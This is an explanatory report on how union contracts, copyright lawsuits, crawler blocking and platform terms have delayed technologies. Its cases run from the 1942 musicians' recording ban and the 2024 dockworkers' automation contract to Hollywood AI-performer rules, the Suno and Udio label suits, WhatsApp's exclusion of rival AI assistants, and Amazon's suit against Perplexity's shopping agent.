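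The government failed to end the ban. A federal court dismissed an antitrust suit in October 1942 because the case involved a labour dispute. The union then told the National War Labor Board, which handled wartime strikes, that the board had no authority because there was no labour dispute. The board ordered the musicians back to work in June 1944, and Petrillo refused. He had once promised to lift the ban if President Roosevelt asked, but when Roosevelt did ask in October 1944, Petrillo refused because most record companies had already signed.

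#### How record companies got round it

The companies had about five weeks' notice and used it to record as much as they could. DownBeat (2022) estimates that these stockpiles lasted about six months. The companies also reissued old records. Columbia had sold fewer than 8,000 copies of Frank Sinatra's "All or Nothing at All" in 1939, and sold a million when it reissued the record in 1943.

Singers could still record, because the ban covered only instrumentalists. In July 1943 Bing Crosby recorded a hit for Decca, the third large company, with a choir instead of a band. Petrillo had approved the session, but when other singers did the same he warned them to stop. Importers brought in some records from Mexico and Cuba, though the British musicians' union helped Petrillo by blocking exports. The ban also cost the companies less because a wartime shortage of shellac, the resin in records, would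 have limited their output anyway.

#### Why Decca settled first

The record companies settled with the musicians' union at different times. Decca, which sold only records and had a smaller stockpile than its two big rivals, signed in September 1943, after 13 months. Newer companies such as Capitol had no old recordings to reissue and also settled early, according to *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter.

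Columbia and RCA Victor held out until 11 November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. Their parent companies' radio income protected them, and they feared that if they paid the union for records, it would also demand payments from the networks. But Decca was selling nearly all the new songs, and in 1944 the government allowed record companies more shellac, so the two companies lost more each month. Their performers were also threatening to leave. The violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had long recorded exclusively for RCA Victor, signed with Decca.

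#### The fund, and what happened on the radio

In February 1943, Petrillo proposed that record companies pay a fee on every record into a union fund for unemployed musicians. The companies at first refused to pay for people they had never employed, but about 600 eventually signed agreements to pay the fee. It ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or 0.7% to 2.5% of the price.

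The fund collected more than $4.5 million and paid for nearly 19,000 free performances at schools, hospitals and other places. Some musicians thought the money went to the wrong people. According to an article published by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM (2016), most of it went to part-time players who earned their living in other jobs.

The union gave up its demand that radio stations stop using records. The fee in the settlement did not raise the price of records, so the settlement cost the stations nothing. By 1949 only 301 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round, and radio employment mostly fell after that.

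Congress outlawed the fund in 1947 by banning employers from paying a union for work nobody had done. Petrillo called a second recording ban, which began on 1 January 1948. The ban ended that December with a new fund, run jointly by the union and the companies, that still pays for free concerts.

Musicians made records until the day the ban began, so the expected lag is zero. The net delay for new instrumental records was 13 months at Decca and 27 at Columbia and RCA Victor, and for recorded music on radio it was zero. Musicians later recorded the songs they had missed, but they could not recreate performances from 1942 and 1943. DownBeat argues that the beginnings of bebop, a new style of jazz, went largely unrecorded. The Oregon chapter says, however, that some bebop players recorded for small companies under false names.

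### The dockworkers' contract, 2024 to 2030

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed East and Gulf Coast ports for three days. Its members went back to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The offer depended on the two sides settling the rules on automation by 15 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). They reached a deal a week before the deadline, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it in February. The contract expires on 30 September 2030.

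It forbids fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also forbids remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the machines that lift containers on and off ships. Other new technology is allowed after a set procedure, which a company must complete before it buys the equipment:

1. The company notifies the union and negotiates with the local branch for up to 120 days.
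2. If they disagree, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
3. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days.
4. The arbitrator issues a binding decision within 30 days of the end of the hearings.

The procedure takes up to 210 days, plus the hearings. An operator that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work there despite its promise not to strike.

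Partly automated cranes can still spread. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes that stack containers on land make some movements automatically and workers finish the job by video link, so one person can run several cranes. The new contract allows remote control, but at newly equipped terminals it requires one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time. Employers can install the technology but lose much of the saving in wages. The Port of Virginia still planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116.

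East Coast terminals are less automated than at least one other American terminal, the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, which uses driverless trucks and cranes under an agreement with a different union. But one terminal is not enough evidence that automated ports load ships faster, and a fully automated terminal might not be worth building at every East Coast port. This contract renewed an earlier ban on full automation, so the net delay could be longer than the six-year term at ports that wanted to automate, and zero at ports that did not.

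The ILA and USMX both called the contract a "win-win" that protects jobs while allowing technology that creates more jobs, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). Dockworkers who spoke anonymously to Labor Notes complained that union leaders had not kept them informed, though they expected the contract to pass. Melissa Atkins, an employment lawyer, told Supply Chain Dive (2025) that automation would remain contentious in all future negotiations.

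### Hollywood's limits on AI performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for nearly four months in 2023, partly over AI. Its agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies, introduced rules for two kinds of AI performance. A digital replica copies a real performer's voice or appearance. A synthetic performer looks like a real person but is not recognisable as any particular one, and no human plays or voices the role.

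| Subject | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Studio must notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any" | Studio must also show "significant additional value" |
| Damages for breaking that rule | Money only | May exceed what an actor would have earned |
| Replica that a performer made independently | Consent, with a freely negotiated fee | Consent, with at least the daily minimum rate and, where they apply, repeat fees |
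| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that begin shooting from July 2027 |
| Licensing performances to outside AI companies for training | Regular talks about payment for training, "if any" | Written notice of each paid licence, and talks about payment, "if any" |
| End of term | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2030 |

The 2023 rule on synthetic performers was weak. The SAG-AFTRA agreement, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), required a studio to negotiate but set no minimum payment and no test for the studio to pass. An arbitrator could award money but could not order a studio to remove a synthetic performer from a film.

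Under the 2026 agreement, studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings significant additional value, beyond what a digital replica of a real actor could provide, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A studio that says a stunt is too dangerous for an actor therefore has to explain why it can't use a replica, which would require the actor's consent and usually payment.

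SAG-AFTRA and the studios did not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, suggested that a character who is artificial in the story might qualify. He told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that he expects a studio to need about a month to get through bargaining and arbitration.

The change to damages may matter more than the test. A studio that owed only the wages it had saved would lose nothing by breaking the rule. An arbitrator can now award more, so a studio has to weigh the savings against damages it cannot predict.

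#### The writers' terms

The Writers Guild of America ratified its own four-year agreement in April 2026, with weaker terms on AI. Studios must hold regular consultation meetings with the guild and tell it if they license writers' work for AI training, but they do not have to pay writers for that licensing. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* suggests that the writers gave up the chance of stronger AI rules in exchange for $321 million from the studios for their health plan.

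#### How much AI use continues

Neither actors' agreement requires studios to publish how often they use AI. Under the 2023 agreement, studios had to discuss their use of AI with the union at least twice a year if the union asked, but they could require confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often studios use AI.

The agreements let a studio use digital tools on an actor's footage for cosmetics, timing, noise reduction and many other changes without asking. A studio may also generate non-human characters, and it may use replicas with consent. TheWrap reported in May 2026 that studios were experimenting more with AI, but two studio sources said synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. If so, the limits on synthetic performers had not yet delayed anything a major studio wanted to release.

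The agreement does not bind producers outside it, so it does not stop projects such as Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI actress. It also leaves a gap for micro-dramas, which are short serials filmed upright for phones. AMPTP members can negotiate pay freely when they make them, and the union can only ask for talks if members begin making them on more than an experimental basis. The notice rule for AI training covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies for AI systems on sale to the public, so a studio that trains a private system on its own films does not have to give notice under it.

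#### What each side wanted

SAG-AFTRA says the limits help preserve the acting profession and other film jobs. In its guide for members, the union warned that a film without actors would need no sets, costumes, cameras or lights (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Crabtree-Ireland also considers the vagueness of the 2026 test an advantage, because studios that cannot predict an arbitrator's decision may prefer to hire an actor.

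The union was expected to ask for a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". A studio using a synthetic performer would have paid what an actor would have earned into a fund, much as record companies had paid into Petrillo's. The studios refused because they did not want to write rules for a technology they had not yet used. They also wanted a longer period without strikes, and a four-year term was their top priority in that year's talks with all the unions.

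Some members wanted stricter terms, arguing that the test is too vague to enforce and that four years is too long because the union cannot strike over AI until 2030. The vagueness is a weakness because one early ruling in a studio's favour could make the test easy to pass. The Tilly Tax would have been easier to enforce, but it would have let a studio use as many synthetic performers as it was willing to pay for.

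The 2026 agreement passed with 91.4% of the vote on a turnout of 19.3%, according to Screen Daily (2026). In 2023 the figures were 78.3% and 38.2%. The share of all eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30% to 18%. Fewer members voted no as well, so the low turnout could reflect contentment or indifference.

### What a four-year term amounts to

The agreement can guarantee at most 48 months of delay, and only at companies that signed it. A studio with a convincing reason to use a synthetic performer waits about one month. The total effect depends on how arbitrators interpret the test and how much work moves to other producers.

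For illustration, suppose the studios that signed make 60% of what Americans watch, and arbitrators would reject three-quarters of the synthetic roles these studios want. The blocked share would be 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, and blocking 45% for four years is equivalent to a total block of 1.8 years. If arbitrators rejected only a quarter of the roles, the equivalent would be 0.6 years. If the studios wanted no synthetic performers anyway, there would be no delay.

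The contract's term also binds the union. In 2026 the union won a stricter test for synthetic performers, less than three years after the first one, but it cannot threaten a strike to tighten the test again until 2030. Independent producers can spend those four years learning to make shows with synthetic casts. If audiences accept those shows, the studios will have a stronger reason to drop the limit at renewal and less to fear from a strike.

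The limit would also be hardest to enforce during a strike. When the actors' previous contracts ended in 2023, the union lost the right to take new claims to arbitration, although most other terms still applied. If the same happened in July 2030, it could not ask an arbitrator to stop studios from replacing strikers with synthetic performers. The 2026 rule against using AI to replace strikers covers only replicas of real performers.

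## Copyright licences for AI training: the case of music generators

Unlike the actors' agreement, which binds only the studios that signed it, copyright also binds AI companies that have never dealt with the owner. Owners of songs, recordings and books have brought copyright suits against the makers of generative AI, systems that learn from existing works and produce new text, sound or images. Suno and Udio, two American services, turn a typed description into a finished song with vocals. Their dispute with the record labels has led to settlements, paid licences and redesigned products.

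### Where copyright can stop a song generator

To build a generator, a company copies recordings onto its own computers and trains a model on their statistical patterns. Suno has admitted using millions of recordings this way, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Such copying needs either permission or, in the United States, a successful claim of fair use. That claim usually depends most on whether the copier made something substantially different and whether it hurt the market for the original. An owner who defeats the claim can threaten the whole product, because a company can't easily remove one label's songs from a finished model and may have to train a new one.

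A song that closely resembles an existing one can infringe copyright no matter how the company trained the model. Filters can prevent much of this infringement. Suno blocks requests for songs that imitate a known artist or track, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and it screens the audio and lyrics that users upload.

Labels also want to control where the finished songs go, since AI songs can compete with theirs on Spotify and Apple Music. Copyright law is little help because it does not protect a musical style, so labels have had to make limits on downloading a condition of their licences.

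A court could accept Suno's training as fair use and still penalise the company for how it obtained the recordings. In August 2026 Universal and Sony accused Suno of bypassing the technology that YouTube uses to prevent downloads, which would break the same law on digital locks that restricted blind Kindle readers. Suno admitted that it had taken audio from YouTube with the program YT-DLP but disputed the labels' right to bring the claim.

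### Sued, but never switched off

Universal, Sony and Warner sued the music generators Suno and Udio on 24 June 2024. They said the services' music would "directly compete with, cheapen, and ultimately drown out" human work (Insurance Journal, 2024). Suno replied that its technology was designed to create new songs, not to memorise old ones.

The labels asked for up to $150,000 per recording and a final ban on training with their music. But *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, notes that the complaints did not mention a preliminary injunction, the kind of order that had crippled Napster. Music publishers did ask for one when they sued Anthropic over song lyrics, but a judge refused it in March 2025.

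Suno grew quickly while the case continued. Asplund estimated in *$147M/year GarageBand for AI music production* (2025) that Suno's annual recurring revenue (a year's income from subscriptions at the current rate) rose from $45 million at the end of 2024 to $147 million in September 2025. Suno says the figure had passed $300 million by February 2026. Its valuation rose from $500 million to $5.4 billion in about a year and a half. More than 100 million people have used the service, and over 2 million pay for it.

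Suno might have grown faster without the record labels' lawsuit. Udio can't serve as a comparison because the labels sued both companies on the same day. But investors did not desert Suno the way Carrier's interviewees said they had deserted digital music after Napster.

The investors accepted a large risk. The original suit against Suno covers 560 recordings, so the labels could win at most $84 million in statutory damages. They then tried to add 61,026 works. The judge said the additions belonged in a separate case, and on 18 September 2026 Universal and Sony filed one over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). If the labels won on every recording in the second suit, damages could range from about $45 million to $9 billion. At $300 million a year in revenue, Suno would take less than two months to bring in the lower amount and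 30 years to bring in the higher one.

### Udio gives up downloads

Universal and Udio settled on 29 October 2025. Udio paid Universal an undisclosed sum and agreed to build a new subscription service trained on licensed music, planned for 2026. It kept its existing service running but switched off downloads at once. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, called this "a significant sacrifice", and PPC Land quoted subscribers who were furious at the lack of warning. Udio gave subscribers extra credits for making songs, and users had 48 hours to download the songs they had already made.

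Warner settled with Udio in November on similar terms. Universal's digital chief, Michael Nash, said that Sanchez had brought the label the idea of changing direction. He added in Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* (2026) that "litigation is the mother of invention", so the lawsuit evidently influenced the plan.

The new service will be an app named Starstruck, where fans can remix existing songs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*, Udio was still preparing it about seven months after the Universal deal, and there was no sign of a launch by early December 2026. Udio plans to mark its songs with digital fingerprints so that other platforms can block any that leave the app, but this works only if those platforms check for the marks. Users can also record whatever their speakers play, much as DAT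 owners got round the limit on digital copying by using the analog connection.

Sony has not settled with Udio. In July 2026 it filed a second suit over 30,117 recordings, after a judge refused to let it add them to the first, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. At the maximum rate, damages would be about $4.5 billion.

### Suno changes its models and limits downloads

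Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025, days after Suno raised $250 million. Suno promised to launch licensed models in 2026, retire its existing ones and limit downloads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Artists would decide whether anyone could use their names, voices or compositions in new AI songs. As part of the deal, Suno bought Warner's concert-listings business, Songkick.

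The download limits took effect on 3 September 2026. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* sets them at 20 songs a month for its cheaper paid plan, Pro, and 60 for the more expensive one, Premier. Free users get seven in total, for personal use only. Music Business Worldwide noted that paying subscribers previously had unlimited downloads. A subscriber now has to use a download on a song before releasing or selling it.

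Subscribers can buy more downloads, so the limit works partly as a charge. Premier subscribers can also export without limit from Suno's professional editing program, Studio. The final rules are a little looser than those in the Warner announcement, under which free users would not have been able to download songs.

Suno launched its licensed v6 models on 9 September. Its product chief, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG*) that the company had trained them from scratch without any Universal or Sony recordings. Suno used music that Warner selected and data on which of two versions of a song users preferred. Shulman (2026) confirmed in *Introducing v6* that Suno would retire all its earlier models.

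Two other music companies had signed by then. BMG had never sued, but its August deal covered Suno's past use of its music as well as future training. In April, Believe, which distributes independent artists' songs to streaming services, had blocked songs made with Suno. It became a partner on 8 September, so its block lasted about five months.

Spotify had waited for all four major labels, but Suno needed only one, because a generator can learn what a chorus sounds like from any large catalogue. Brody said that much of what improves the models is "not the data". He has an interest in saying so while two labels are suing over the data, and outsiders can't test the claim because Suno has not published what it trained on. If he is right, a label can't stop a generator by refusing a training licence, although it can keep its own artists' voices and songs out of the product.

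Universal and Sony say v6 also infringes their rights, because Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno says v6 benefits from what the company learned with earlier models. Suno's users had been choosing between songs those models produced, so a court may have to decide whether a company can keep the benefit of a model after retiring it.

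### Closed platforms or downloads

Universal wants AI music services to be closed, so that users can play with songs inside the app but can't take them out. Nash argues that a service trained on artists' work should not produce rivals to those artists on Spotify. When asked whether this was why Universal had not settled with Suno, he said he had to be careful because of the lawsuit, but indicated that it was.

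Nash is concerned partly about how streaming services pay. They generally divide a pool of money according to how often people play each song. If AI songs take 5% of plays, everyone else shares $95 million of a $100 million pool, although listeners pay as much as before. Universal withdrew its music from TikTok for about three months in 2024, partly because TikTok proposed to pay for AI-generated music on the same basis as artists' recordings. Nash says the new agreement prevents this.

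Mass uploads are a problem. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal* reports that Spotify removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the year to September 2025. But that figure covers all kinds of spam and doesn't measure how many plays AI songs took from human artists. A monthly limit, fingerprints and Spotify's filters might deal with mass uploads without stopping ordinary users from sharing a song.

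Paul Sinclair, Suno's music chief and a former Warner executive, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". He said streaming would not exist as we know it if the industry had locked music into closed systems for the past 25 years. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’* gives his other examples, such as video platforms where fans post clips set to music.

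The streaming comparison is weak, since Spotify is a closed system whose subscribers can't take songs elsewhere. Sinclair's point about people who make music is stronger. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos and then finishes the songs with his producers, which he could not do on a service without downloads.

Warner has licensed both Suno, which kept downloads, and Udio, which did not. Music Business Worldwide's founder, Tim Ingham, suggested that Warner let Suno keep them because it feared losing the market to unregulated foreign companies. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, mentioned Suno's rapid growth. With millions of users and money for lawyers, Suno was probably better able than Udio to insist on keeping downloads.

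In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union that imposed the 1942 recording ban, sued Universal and Warner for licensing its members' recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians. Universal replied that its agreement with the union sets no rate for this use.

### Universal, Sony and GEMA in late 2026

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. On 30 October 2026 Suno asked the court to pause the labels' second suit until it rules on fair use in the first. The judge has set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely within three years of the first suit.

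Universal is trying to stop the form of AI music that Suno sells, but it has licensed other companies to offer different forms. In September it signed a multi-year agreement with ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, for a platform where fans can remix songs by artists who agree to take part. Spotify is also building a remix tool with Universal's permission.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, won a case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists the four infringements that the court found:

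- Suno copied the songs in the United States to train its model.
- The model itself contained copies of the songs.
- Suno offered that model to the public.
- The model's outputs reproduced the songs.

The judges applied American law to the training and rejected fair use, partly because Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some detail. In a case brought by the picture agency Getty, a British court had ruled that an image generator was not a copy of the images it was trained on.

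The judgment prohibits Suno from closely imitating the six songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, but it does not close the service in Germany. Suno must also disclose related profits. The judgment was not yet final when the German music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026). The court's reasoning could harm Suno more than the order, because a filter can stop a model from reproducing "Daddy Cool", but if the model itself is an unlawful copy, Suno would have to withdraw or retrain it. Suno had already committed to retiring the models in question, which limits the immediate effect.

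Settling with one label does not end Suno's legal risk, because other rights owners are also suing. Royalty collectors in Denmark and Canada have sued Suno, and Round Hill, a music publisher, is seeking about $1 billion from Suno and Bright Data, the data-gathering company that defeated Meta and X in court. In November 2026, groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music filed further suits (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

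### What users lost, and for how long

Users already had these features, so the expected lag is zero. The lengths run to 5 December 2026.

| Feature | Lost or limited from | Length so far |
|---|---|---|
| Making songs on Suno or Udio | Never | 0 |
| Downloading songs from Udio | 29 October 2025 | 13 months |
| Unlimited downloads for Suno's paying subscribers | 3 September 2026 | 3 months |
| Suno's earlier models | September 2026 | Permanent |

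Udio's users have lost the most, since they cannot export songs from the service. Suno subscribers who finish five songs a month have lost nothing, but those who used to export hundreds of tracks must now pay for more or switch to the professional program.

The effect of Suno's change of models on users is harder to estimate. The company says v6 is better than the models it replaced, and if so, users lost little. But Suno might have released an even better model, or released one sooner, if it had been free to use every recording.

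Other users are still waiting for a way to remix well-known artists' songs or use their voices with permission. Universal and Udio announced such a product in October 2025, and Suno calls its own version "phase two". Thirteen months later there had been no general launch, though Gatie was already letting fans remix his songs on Suno. Some of that time went to ordinary development, and no such product would have been lawful without the artists' consent.

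### What the suits over text have stopped

Two California judges ruled on AI training in June 2025. One ruled for Anthropic on training, but not on its library of pirated books. The other found that Meta's use of copyrighted books was fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that such training would often be unlawful because AI output might flood the market for the originals. The record labels make much the same argument against Suno.

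Neither ruling took a model off the market. Under its $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept selling its chatbot, Claude. The payment, about $3,000 a book, did not include a licence for future use. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to train an AI company's models. The two sums cover different things, but a developer that expects a similar settlement has some reason to buy a licence first.

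The lawsuit against ROSS Intelligence took a product off the market years before any court decided the case. ROSS sold a legal search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020 over the use of Westlaw's case summaries as training material, and ROSS closed in January 2021, saying that the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that this was not fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle the cases against chatbots. Even a ruling for ROSS would have come more than five years after it closed. Suno survived a similar threat because its investors kept funding it.

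The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its case was still pending in November 2026, as were those of other newspapers and authors. OpenAI has kept ChatGPT on sale throughout. GEMA won a judgment against OpenAI over song lyrics in Munich in November 2025, which is under appeal.

Some lawsuits have changed what a chatbot will produce. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic agreed in early 2025 to keep the filters that prevent Claude from reproducing their lyrics. Developers can usually add such filters without retraining a model.

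### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Publishers who don't want to sue can try to keep AI companies from collecting their pages. A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies what it finds. Website owners can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt, but the file is only a request that crawlers can ignore.

Requests of this kind multiplied after ChatGPT appeared. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked 14,000 web domains that supply common AI training collections. Within a single year, websites had closed off about 5% of all the text in one of these collections, C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, although such terms may not bind a crawler's owner.

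The audit counted websites' instructions to crawlers but did not measure whether crawlers followed them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* by changing the robots.txt instructions on their university's websites and watching 130 identifiable bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The experiment covered a single institution and could not fully track bots that hid their identity, which probably comply less often.

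Technical blocks are harder to ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that lets a site charge crawlers for each visit. Even a perfect block doesn't affect the copies that developers have already made.

To measure how obeying these requests affects a model, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained language models on web text with and without the pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. The two versions did about equally well on general knowledge. In specialised fields such as biomedical research, leaving out the major publishers made the models worse. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect on larger ones might be bigger or smaller.

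The general result makes sense if the web repeats most common facts many times, because a model can then learn them from pages that remain open. A medical publisher's articles have fewer substitutes, so the publisher has more power to charge for a licence or to leave a model worse at medicine by refusing one.

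## Platform terms that shut out AI assistants and agents

Publishers that block crawlers withhold training material, while WhatsApp, Amazon and Slack can keep a finished AI product from working on their services because they control access to customers or customers' data. An AI assistant answers questions in conversation, as ChatGPT does. An AI agent also acts for its user, for example by logging in to a shop and placing an order.

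A platform usually starts by rewriting its terms of service to forbid the rival product. It can then enforce the terms without going to court, by switching off an interface or blocking certain visitors. If the rival gets round the block, the platform can sue. Terms of service bind only those who accept them, so American platforms have also sued under laws against hacking, which apply to everyone.

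### WhatsApp bans rival assistants, then charges them

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. Until October 2025 its terms did not restrict AI assistants, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and the Spanish service Luzia offered theirs through it. On 15 October Meta, which owns WhatsApp, banned general-purpose assistants from the API but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. The ban covered only products whose main function was AI, so a shop could still use a bot to answer customers' questions. It applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp, according to PPC Land (2026).

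The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, opened an investigation into Meta in December. In February it told the company that it might impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply during an investigation. On 4 March, two days after replying to the Commission, Meta lifted its ban on rival assistants and began charging their providers a fee.

The Commission concluded that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). If an assistant's maker paid a hypothetical 5 cents per reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost it $30 a month, which few free services could recover from advertising.

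On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the free access that existed before 15 October, and gave it five working days to comply. The table assumes that Meta met the 16 June deadline.

| Period | Assistants new to WhatsApp | Assistants already on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban, until 4 March | 20 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Access for a fee, 4 March to 16 June | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Total without free access | 35 weeks | 22 weeks |

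The existing assistants already worked on WhatsApp, so their expected lag is zero. Their net delay is 22 weeks if the fee kept them out as effectively as the ban, and 7 weeks if they could afford it. Users could open the same assistants in a browser or a separate app throughout.

### Meta's defence

Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. An appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Meta had to obey unless a judge paused the order.

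The Commission published its full decision in October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta had opposed an order by arguing that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments.

Meta's complaint about free use has some merit. Carrying other companies' messages costs money, and an assistant that chats all day may send far more of them than a shop confirming orders. This would justify a fee to cover the cost, but Meta began with a ban. Meta AI also had an advantage whatever the price, because any fee Meta charged its own assistant would only move money within the company.

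The argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp is stronger for OpenAI than for smaller companies. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT through its own app and website. Luzia and Zapia, an assistant from the Colombian company Brainlogic, had much less reach outside WhatsApp.

The order is an interim measure, and the European Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the Commission needed evidence of an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It found that Meta had probably been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023, and that Meta had closed an interface it had built for outsiders and previously let them use. If the Commission eventually decides that Meta did not break the law, the order will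 have given rivals free access that Meta was entitled to refuse.

### Italy, Brazil and the countries that did nothing

Italy acted before the Commission. Its competition authority extended an existing investigation of Meta to cover the new terms on 25 November 2025, and in late December it ordered Meta to suspend them, before the ban took effect for assistants already on WhatsApp. The Commission at first left Italy out of its own case and added it in April 2026, after Meta had replaced the ban with the fee.

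Brazil's competition authority, CADE, suspended the policy in January 2026 and set a fine of 250,000 reais, about $50,000, for each day that Meta disobeyed. WhatsApp has more than 150 million users in Brazil, and 99% of smartphone owners there have installed it.

The European penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its yearly turnover for breaking an interim order and add daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of $200 billion, roughly Meta's size, those payments could reach $27 million a day, while the Brazilian fine would total about $18 million over a full year.

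The Commission's order covers only the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In any country where no authority had acted and Meta's original ban was still in force on 5 December 2026, the assistants Meta removed in January had been absent for 46 weeks, about twice as long as in most of Europe.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon's opponent, the AI search company Perplexity, did not need Amazon's permission to connect. Its web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find products and place orders on Amazon for a customer who has logged in.

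Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet agent in early August 2025. It told Perplexity that its conditions of use required AI agents to identify themselves, and complained that Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome, according to a letter from Amazon (2025) to Perplexity's chief executive. On 19 August, Amazon introduced a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, PPC Land reported, citing Amazon's later court complaint.

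Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, whether or not the account holders had agreed.

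The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it for the length of the appeal on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The measurable delay for Comet's users is therefore the day or less that Amazon's barrier held in August 2025. Some shoppers may have avoided the agent because of the lawsuit, but nobody seems to have measured this.

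### Why the court ruled for Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers when the Assistant went shopping. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how the agent works:

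1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something, and the browser on the user's computer loads the Amazon page.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser follows them and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges held that the Assistant was a tool and could not be the "whoever" in the statute, so it was the user who accessed the site, with the tool's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

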